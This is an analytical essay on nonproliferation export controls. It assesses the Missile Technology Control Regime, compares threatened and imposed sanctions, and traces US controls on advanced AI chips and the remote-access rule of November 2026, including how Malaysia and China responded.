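The main assessments of the MTCR rest on different kinds of evidence. Bowen, writing on its tenth anniversary, followed individual missile programmes. Spector's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018) mapped which countries had powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Alberque and Wright looked at how widely missiles and missile-making skills had spread. CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), a review by a panel under former CIA head Robert Gates, examined how far an intelligence forecast could rely on the regime. RAND's *Assessment of the Proliferation of Certain Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2018), which Congress ordered, studied large drones.

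| Assessment | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gates panel, released by the CIA | Technical record of long-range missile programmes | A "positive influence", but a weak basis for a forecast |
| Bowen | Histories of missile programmes, 1987–1997 | Slowed the spread dramatically; failed against determined states |
| Spector | Countries with missiles above the MTCR threshold | Spread "suppressed to a remarkable degree" |
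| Alberque and Wright | Spread of missiles and production skills to 2021 | Bought time and raised costs; left the original problem unsolved |
| RAND | Countries with large drones | Spread accelerating |

The four assessments of missiles agree more than their tone suggests. All say the regime makes missiles harder or more politically damaging to acquire, and none claims that it can stop a government that badly wants them. Alberque and Wright think a state willing to accept those burdens will probably acquire missiles unless the regime's members add rewards or punishments of their own.

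Bowen cites the best evidence of delay, from the analyst Aaron Karp. By 1997 Iran, Iraq and North Korea were mostly still building missiles derived from two old Soviet designs, the Scud and the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile. Only Brazil, Israel and India had got further, and all three had started well before 1987, while they could still get Western help. Comparing early and late starters is about as close as anyone can come to a control group, but the comparison is rough because India and Israel also had stronger scientific establishments than most of the late starters.

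The barrier didn't last. By 2018, according to Spector, North Korea had demonstrated a missile with a range of about 8,000 km, enough to reach the western United States. Iran's new medium-range missile was probably based on a North Korean model. The two countries had helped each other in secret, largely beyond the reach of other countries' export controls.

### A forecast that came true

In November 1995 US intelligence agencies forecast that no new country would have a ballistic missile able to reach the mainland United States in the next 15 years. Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defence, and several accused the agencies of playing down the threat to suit a Democratic president. The forecast relied partly on the MTCR. In the declassified text, the CIA projects that the regime would continue to limit transfers significantly, with some leakage.

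Critics singled out that assumption. One, quoted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Missile Threats to the United States*, listed it among several that were "ludicrous". GAO made the more useful complaint that the agencies had presented critical assumptions as fact-based judgements. GAO said such an estimate should identify its assumptions, give odds where possible, and explore unlikely futures that would change its conclusions.

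The Gates panel found no political interference but concluded that the forecast placed "too much of a burden" on the regime, because compliance is voluntary. The panel thought Russia and especially China withheld intercontinental missile technology mainly out of self-interest. It credited the regime with identifying the key technologies and making their sale a legitimate subject for diplomats to raise.

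The panel still thought the forecast was right, for reasons that had little to do with export controls. China had taken more than 20 years to develop an intercontinental missile, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher. Even a country that secretly obtained all the parts would have to make them work together, build a warhead that could survive re-entry, and test the missile in the open for several years.

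The agencies' forecast ran to 2010 and was right, since North Korea didn't flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017. But this is weak evidence that the MTCR worked, because we would also expect slow progress if rockets were simply hard to build. The controls presumably added to the difficulty, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the engineering problems.

### Which technologies the regime could hold back

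Spector's map shows ten countries with both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles, a smaller group with only the missiles, and a great majority with neither. Most of that majority never tried to build either, so the fact that they have neither is weak evidence that export controls worked.

The countries that gave something up are better evidence. Besides the cases from the early 1990s, Spector lists the Scud-type missiles that Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia destroyed, and Libya's promise in 2003 to eliminate its own. Spector concedes that outside events helped in virtually every case, since the Soviet Union had collapsed and many governments wanted to join Western institutions. The regime plausibly contributed by giving diplomats an agreed standard to insist on when such opportunities came, though this is hard to test. The list also includes China's decision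 not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but that item is doubtful because some American intelligence assessments reportedly contradicted it.

Results also depended on the technology. Alberque and Wright count three countries with cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 in 2021, plus one armed group. Their count must exclude anti-ship missiles, since Bowen cites a 1990s estimate that more than 70 countries had over 75,000 of those. Bowen thought long-range cruise missiles would inevitably spread, because a cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft and many countries can make or buy the parts. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, says the MTCR slowed the spread of long-range ballistic missiles but had difficulty containing cruise missiles.

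CSIS attributes the early successes to the market of the time, when the United States and its allies had a commanding lead in the technology and could concentrate on a specific problem, the spread of Scuds to Soviet clients. Neither condition holds today. Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply Russia.

The harshest verdict on the MTCR is poor evidence about missiles, because it comes from a RAND study of drones. According to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, which argues for taking drones out of the regime, a report for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that the regime "has not achieved its core purpose". Hudson takes that purpose to be stopping the spread of cruise and ballistic missiles. The report was RAND (2018), and its catalogue summary describes its subject as certain remotely piloted aircraft that the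 MTCR covers.

RAND's research is good evidence about drones. Defense News' *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018) reports RAND's count of ten countries operating drones above the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold and more than 15 operating drones just below it. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the buyers that turned to China after the United States refused them. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* quotes RAND's finding that the spread of large drones "is accelerating".

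Sanctions have not obviously done better. The UN Security Council embargoed missile technology to North Korea and, in effect, to Iran, using the MTCR annex as its list of banned items. Spector notes that these embargoes left governments almost no discretion, and that countries also had to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea. The United States threatened to freeze the assets of foreigners who dealt with blacklisted parties. Both countries' missile programmes kept growing. If we judged sanctions by these two countries, we would conclude that the toughest measures are the least effective.

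### Why imposed sanctions look like failures

Suppose 100 governments would each start a forbidden weapons programme if nobody objected, and each would gain 5 from it. If sanctioned, 80 of them would lose 12 each, because they depend on the country threatening sanctions. The other 20 are more isolated and would lose only 2 each.

If every government is certain that sanctions would follow, 80 of the 100 programmes never start. The governments behind the other 20 go ahead and are sanctioned, and perhaps two give up because the sanctions are worse than they expected. A scholar who studies imposed sanctions will find two successes in 20 cases, or 10 percent, even though the policy has stopped 82 of the 100 programmes.

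Suppose instead that the governments see only a 30 percent chance of sanctions. The expected cost to the dependent ones is then 3.6, which is less than 5, so all 100 start. If sanctions are imposed, the 80 give up, along with the same two as before, and the scholar finds a success rate of 82 percent. Sanctions look about eight times as successful, even though the threat is weaker and 100 programmes have begun instead of 20.

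This selection effect doesn't prove that the threat deterred many governments. If 70 of the 80 dependent governments had never wanted the weapon, the threat would have deterred only ten, and the scholar would still see two successes in 20. To work out how many it deterred, we need to know which governments would have started a programme without the threat.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, tests whether the threat of American sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear programmes. It uses a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The test depends on a change in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and Washington began to impose them regularly. If threats deter,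 countries that rely on the United States for trade or protection should have become less likely to start nuclear programmes after that.

Miller finds that they did. Since then, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons, and sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. So imposed sanctions have a low success rate, while fewer countries are trying to build the bomb, much as in the first version of the example.

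Dependence on the United States could have discouraged nuclear weapons in other ways. A country under American military protection has less need for its own bomb, and Miller acknowledges that dependent states may also be more sensitive to norms the United States promotes. The comparison over time partly addresses this objection, since many of these countries were already under American protection before the laws changed. It is less useful for ruling out the effects of other changes in the same period, such as the growing acceptance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller later wrote a book on the subject, and the reviewers in a 2019 roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, generally agreed that it made a strong contribution, especially on whether sanctions work.

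### When the threat is enough

In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for successes that earlier studies of sanctions had missed. The standard data set showed a success rate of 34 percent for 1900–1990, and a critic who re-examined it put the figure at 5 percent. But only five of the data set's 116 cases had ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed.

In theory, many more targets should give in before sanctions start, because sanctions hurt both sides and a target that expects to give in eventually does better to do so early. Sanctions should mainly occur when one side misjudges the other's resolve, or when the two sides expect so much future conflict that neither dares to concede.

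Threats over security are often secret, so Drezner studied American disputes with other governments over trade barriers, labour rights and the environment, where US law usually requires a formal public warning. He counted a case as a success only if the other government changed its policy and carried out the change.

| Type of dispute | Threat only: cases | Success rate | Sanctions imposed: cases | Success rate |
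|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour rights | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The overall gap of 25 percentage points probably understates the difference. Environmental disputes had the highest success rates and made up most of the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions, which raises the average success rate for imposed sanctions. Comparing disputes of the same type, and weighting each type by its number of cases, widens the gap to about 35 points. The difference for trade disputes alone narrowly misses the usual standards of statistical significance, so the result depends more on the other two types.

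Despite these figures, a government still has reason to impose the sanctions it threatens. In many of the environmental cases, the target gave in within days of the sanctions, once it realised the threat wasn't a bluff. Countries that see this happen to others have more reason to believe the next threat.

Drezner accepts that success rates may be lower when security is at stake, but expects the same gap between threats and imposed sanctions. Russia's treatment of its neighbours during the 1990s provides some support for this. One data set listed five cases in which Russia imposed sanctions, of which 40 percent succeeded. Drezner's own list, which included threats, had 39 cases, of which 59 percent succeeded. The two lists used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

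### From nuclear programmes to exporters

A company that sells forbidden parts usually wants money, and a government can take away more money than the sale is worth. In this respect, exporters are more like the targets in Drezner's trade disputes than like a government that wants a nuclear weapon, such as North Korea.

Legitimate business also gives a company something to lose. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) similarly argues that civilian nuclear power attracts monitoring and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, even though it might seem to bring the country closer to a bomb. An electronics firm with American customers, or a bank that handles dollars, should likewise be easy to deter.

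Other differences make exporters harder to deter. A shipment of chips takes days, whereas a nuclear programme takes years and has an obvious owner. If one trader drops out, another can register a company and fill the order. Threats may therefore deter every established firm and still fail to stop the trade, because the business passes to firms with nothing at stake in the country making the threat.

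CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) points out that even a credible threat of severe sanctions deters only if the target is confident that restraint will spare it. A trader who expects to be blacklisted either way has little reason to turn down a sale.

### Electronics for Russia

Western controls on Russia allow a closer look at exporters, because customs records show where much of the trade went. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and other allies banned exports of most electronics with military uses. For nearly two years they enforced the bans mainly by penalizing violators at home and blacklisting individual foreign traders.

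Direct Western trade with Russia collapsed after the sanctions, and some of it went through other countries instead. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose after the sanctions, and rose more for goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. These routes replaced only a small part of the lost trade. China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were more important for electronics.

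By 2023 Russia had recovered much of its supply. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the kinds of goods found on the battlefield were worth only about 10 percent less than before the invasion. Imports of a wider group of components that the arms industry needs were down nearly 30 percent. Both figures measure spending, so if prices rose, the quantities fell by more.

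On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order allowing the US Treasury to cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system for handling significant transactions for Russia's arms industry, even if no American was involved. Losing access to dollars would cost a large bank far more than losing any Russian client.

The banks reacted before the Treasury had sanctioned any of them under the order. In February 2024 the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which was popular with Russian importers, had stopped handling their payments. Other Chinese banks held transfers for weeks or sent them back. Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter.

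Trade in the goods of most military concern followed a similar path. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, using Chinese customs data, found that China's exports to Russia of items on the allies' high-priority list peaked at over $600 million in December 2023 and had roughly halved by the spring. December was an unusually high month, perhaps because buyers hurried to beat the new rules, so the halving overstates the effect. But the timing and the fall in Turkish trade strongly suggest that the threat of sanctions on banks caused most of the drop.

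Trade then adapted, and China's total exports to Russia ended 2024 about 4 percent higher than in 2023. Importers paid through small regional banks with little American business, or hired agents in third countries who charged a commission. Exports fell by about a tenth in 2025, but much of the drop came from a slump in car sales, which had little to do with export controls.

The lasting effect was higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies calculated that China's export prices for controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. Relative to other buyers, Russian buyers were therefore paying about 70 percent more than before, plus payment agents' fees. Some of the rise may reflect a shift to more expensive models. Some of it also came before December 2023, so the figure measures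 the cost of all the controls together, and we can't say how much the threat to banks added.

The penalties that followed were consistent with the selection effect. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned two small Chinese banks based in towns on the Russian border, neither of which had much business in Europe to lose. China responded the next month by sanctioning two Lithuanian banks.

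## How US chip controls bind firms and countries abroad

Chinese banks turned away Russian payments because the banks needed dollars. The United States has similar leverage over foreign chip companies because nearly every factory that makes advanced chips uses American equipment and design software. It uses that leverage to regulate sales between foreign companies, even when the goods never enter the United States.

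### One sale from Taiwan to Singapore

Suppose a data-centre operator in Singapore orders servers containing 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. Nvidia designed the chip in California. TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese firm builds the servers and ships them directly to Singapore.

Whether the sale needs a US licence depends first on how powerful the chip is. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, well above the limit of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable, since a chip typically performs about half as many operations a second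 on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones.

The foreign direct product rule then brings the chip under US law. It extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and TSMC uses both. Re-export licences in the CoCom years mostly covered American goods and parts, but this rule also covers a chip with no American parts if it was made with American tools. According to Morrison Foerster, the version for advanced chips applies whatever the chip's destination.

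Shipping these chips to Singapore has required a US licence since 19 November 2026, so the Taiwanese firm must apply to Washington first. The shipment would be exempt if the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

The seller also needs a licence, whatever the destination, if the buyer's ultimate parent company is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS applies a presumption of denial if such a buyer is itself outside the embargoed countries. The seller must check every party to the deal against the Entity List and ask who will rent the chips.

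American courts can't easily imprison a Taiwanese manager, but BIS can fine a foreign company that breaks these rules, put it on the Entity List or ban others from supplying it with American goods. TSMC could not run its most advanced factories for long without American machines, parts and software, and many of its largest customers are American. Like Israel in 1991, it could lose far more than it would earn from any single forbidden sale.

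The headquarters test has been easier to get around than the rest. BIS introduced it in October 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed, a company now accused of diverting chips to China, passed to a newly incorporated Singapore firm. This made Megaspeed Singaporean on paper, and sellers shipped it billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence. McGuire, who worked on the Biden administration's National Security Council, also points out that selling chips to a Chinese company's American subsidiary needs no licence because it is not an export.

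### Four years of changing limits

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Nvidia cut the exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing performance the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

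A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by dropping the limit on data exchange. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the National Law Review, this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

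The density limit stops designers from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and has an area of 814 square millimetres. If a designer cut it into four, each quarter would score about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 19 because its area would also be a quarter of the original. BIS controls chips that score 1,600 or more if their density is at least 5.92, so all four would need a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, a full-sized chip with much of its processing power removed, which scored about 2,400 and had a density of about 3.

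The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries besides China, partly by using an existing US list of countries of missile proliferation concern. That list includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. American officials worried more about chips passing through those countries to China than about the countries building rockets.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended the requirement worldwide. Companies in 18 close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have had quotas. The basic quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also contained the first controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain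 closed AI models.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The American chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), strongly objected that the quotas would cover mainstream products regardless of how the buyer used them or how few it bought. Several governments also protested, and days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

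However, BIS left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters couldn't be sure which of the older requirements the rule had replaced were back in force. Foreign sellers who wanted to comply would have had trouble working out how. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a dispute over whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could have bought Blackwell chips without a licence during this period. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that they needed one, and Trump administration officials denied that there had ever been a gap in the controls.

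### Selling chips to China

While BIS was adding rules for third countries, the White House was allowing some sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China.

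In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had kept out of China since 2022, and more memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on processing performance and meet a limit on memory speed. These chips include the H200 but not the B200.

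The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants to certify that the American market has enough of the chip and that sales to China won't delay American orders. It also keeps the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

Charging for permission to export is legally difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

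The charge also makes the controls harder to defend abroad. Washington asks foreign companies to give up Chinese customers because the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, yet it sells China some of those chips and takes a quarter of the price. One security argument for limited sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and deprive Huawei of customers. That argument does not depend on how much the US Treasury receives.

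Licences have also helped to win investment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each for a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, whose governments had promised to invest heavily in the United States. A government that wants more chips every year has a continuing reason to keep its promises, as Russia did with satellite launches. But licences do less to support the controls if a buyer can earn chips by investing money rather than by controlling where the chips go.

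### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS published a 132-page rule that took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment period. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

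The most important change concerns renting chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese company chips that would have required a licence to ship to that company.

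The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips according to how the data centre will use them, without reversing the bureau's old opinion. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

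"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 330 B200s or 760 H200s, so the operator in Singapore could rent out a third of its 1,000 chips to Chinese customers before reaching the limit. BIS set the limit well below the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that leading AI companies use to train their models, but high enough that it doesn't affect small Chinese customers.

A Chinese developer might try to rent 300 chips in each of ten data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the chips in facilities that share work over a network, so the ten would count as one if the developer connected them. Separate facilities would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Each could still run its own copy of a finished model, so the limit constrains training more than everyday use.

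The control continues after delivery. If the Singapore operator starts with local customers and later signs up a large Chinese customer, it then needs a licence, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Data centre operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some of them bought their chips lawfully and signed their contracts when BIS's published position was that renting was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

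The penalty for these operators is losing access to future chips. That will worry a company that is expanding and expects to replace its equipment every few years. It will matter much less to a company that already has all the chips it wants and a Chinese customer willing to pay to use them until they wear out.

BIS will review licence applications under the rule case by case, so McGuire overstates it in writing that the rule prohibits China from renting large quantities of chips that it could not buy. A Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore that wants to buy the chips faces a presumption of denial, while a Singaporean one that wants to rent them to the same Chinese company does not. The strictness of the control will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

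BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show people. It reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, and companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese creator of TikTok, are obvious candidates for it. But chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS has to rely on the operator to know what its customer is running. The founders of the MTCR refused to make such an exception for satellite launchers.

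The rule's second part adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transactions.

BIS presumably finds American companies easier to supervise, since it can fine them and prosecutors can bring their managers to trial. The exemption also gives these companies an advantage, because an American cloud company in Malaysia can install new chips while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. French officials complained of a similar American advantage in the CoCom years.

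| Who gets the Blackwell chips | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany with German customers | No | No requirement for the country, owner or use |
| German company in Germany, renting 400 B200s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Remote-access control |
| German company in Germany, renting 400 B200s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No | Recommender exemption |
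| Singaporean company in Singapore with local customers | Yes | Country requirement |
| American company in Singapore with local customers | No, but the seller must report | Exemption for US headquarters |
| American company in Singapore, renting 400 B200s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Remote-access control |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Germany | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Headquarters test |
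| Chinese company's subsidiary in the United States | No | The sale is not an export |

### What foundries must assume

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent American AI chips might design its own and have TSMC or Samsung make them. The foundry sees the design but may not know who is behind the order. In 2024, chips that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei's AI processors.

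The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, if a chip designer isn't on BIS's approved or authorised lists, the foundry must presume that any advanced processor it makes for that designer is a controlled AI chip meant for data centres. The designer's word is not enough to overcome this presumption.

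One way to overcome it is to show that a chip has few enough transistors, the tiny switches it is made of. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 if the chip is packaged without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The limit rises to 40 billion from 2029. By comparison, an H100 has 80 billion. A packaging company can estimate a chip's transistor count itself.

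The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. McGuire says the Biden administration had already written restrictions to stop Chinese shell companies from using TSMC and Samsung, but that they "were not being fully enforced". This part of the rule should be relatively easy to police, because very few companies can make chips this advanced, compared with the thousands of traders who can resell them.

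### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

The Commerce Department announces in the summary of the November rule that it will monitor whether countries tolerate evasion. For those that do, it will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for the advanced chips they buy, and lowering their status in the US export control system. It will also consider putting foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to them.

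The measures against countries are state sanctions, and the MTCR has nothing comparable. Even the 1990 missile law exempted exports that a member government had authorised. Under the November rule, a government's approval doesn't protect an export, and the government can itself be punished for failing to act. The closest precedent is the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for cutting off aid, though no president ever used it to do so.

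Some parts of this threat are more believable than others. Adding a country to the licence list needs only a decision by the Commerce Secretary after consultation, and BIS has just added five countries at once. Import restrictions would cost American buyers money and need a separate legal basis, probably Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which requires a Commerce Department investigation and a decision by the president. Lowering a country's status would affect many goods besides chips and hurt honest companies, including American companies that have invested there, as well as smugglers.

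Punishing a whole country might still work better than punishing one trader after another, since a country can't re-register under a new name. It would also give honest data-centre operators a reason to press their government to act against smugglers, since the operators would lose their own chips if it didn't.

But governments may doubt that good behaviour will spare them, because the summary does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. It could mean refusing to investigate, investigating too slowly, or lacking the customs officers and records to enforce the rule.

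Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that Washington could not expect his government to enforce US chip rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he wants the United States to supply the importers' names so that Malaysia can track shipments in a public registry. Washington should be able to supply them for new sales, since licence applications name the buyer and sellers must report licence-exempt sales. For chips that arrived before November, it would need records from Nvidia and the server makers.

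### How Malaysia and others have responded

Malaysia has a great deal to lose. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and its semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit.

Malaysia reacted within days. On 18 November, before the rule took effect, Johari said that data-centre operators should comply. The next day a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government has since ordered the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with seven companies that Washington blacklisted in November.

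This looks like a success for American pressure, but we can't credit all of it to the threat of state sanctions. Malaysia had required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and the new licence requirement and the blacklisting came at about the same time as the threat. The reviews and orders are also evidence only that the government wants to appear cooperative, and China's promises about missile exports looked good at this stage too.

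The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim will accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He described the American condition as requiring American firms to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The summary of the November rule contains no such requirement, so he may have been referring to other trade talks with Washington.

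The Malaysian government was still asking Washington to clarify the data-centre rule's licensing requirements and how the rule applies to data centres that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The second question matters most to operators whose tenants sublet capacity.

Malaysia's position is reasonable from its own point of view, since it has no law against serving Chinese customers and the United States itself sells China some advanced chips. But Malaysia has less room to refuse American demands than European governments had in the Soviet pipeline dispute, because it can't yet buy enough comparable chips from anyone else. If Huawei could supply them, American refusals to sell chips would send customers to China, as refusals to sell drones did.

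### China's controls on rare earths

The strongest resistance comes from China, which processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. These metals go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and the machines that make chips. China had no comparable way to shut down American factories during the missile disputes of the 1990s.

China has restricted mineral exports in response to chip controls more than once. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials that chip and weapons makers use. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, this time in response to American tariffs. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets.

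In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced its version of the US foreign direct product rule, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, or made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Chinese officials had probably been drafting such a detailed rule for more than ten days, so the Entity List change may have prompted them to announce it rather than to write it.

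Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October 2025, and both governments then suspended their new rules for a year. They have since extended parts of this truce into January 2027.

The suspension weakens controls on AI chips less than controls on goods that need no licence for most buyers, such as many parts for chip-making machines. A listed firm can still order those goods through an unlisted subsidiary. For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, whether or not they are listed.

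The bargain shows that China can make the United States withdraw a control it has imposed. A threat by China to withhold rare earths may also be enough to stop the United States from adopting new controls, though nobody can count the controls prevented this way. *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi when the two leaders met again in September.

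The United States still introduced the remote-access rule in November 2026, only a week after extending its truce with China. Officials may have judged that China would object less to a rule about data centres in other countries than to one that hit its listed companies directly. They may also have been responding to Congress, where the Megaspeed allegations had increased support for tighter controls. Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

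### The AI Overwatch Act

Many in Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The original House bill modelled this power on the process for arms sales, which lawmakers can review and vote to block.

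In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include the act and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it are much more likely to pass than they would be alone.

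On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the defense bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign it. McGuire expects Congress to finish by the end of the year.

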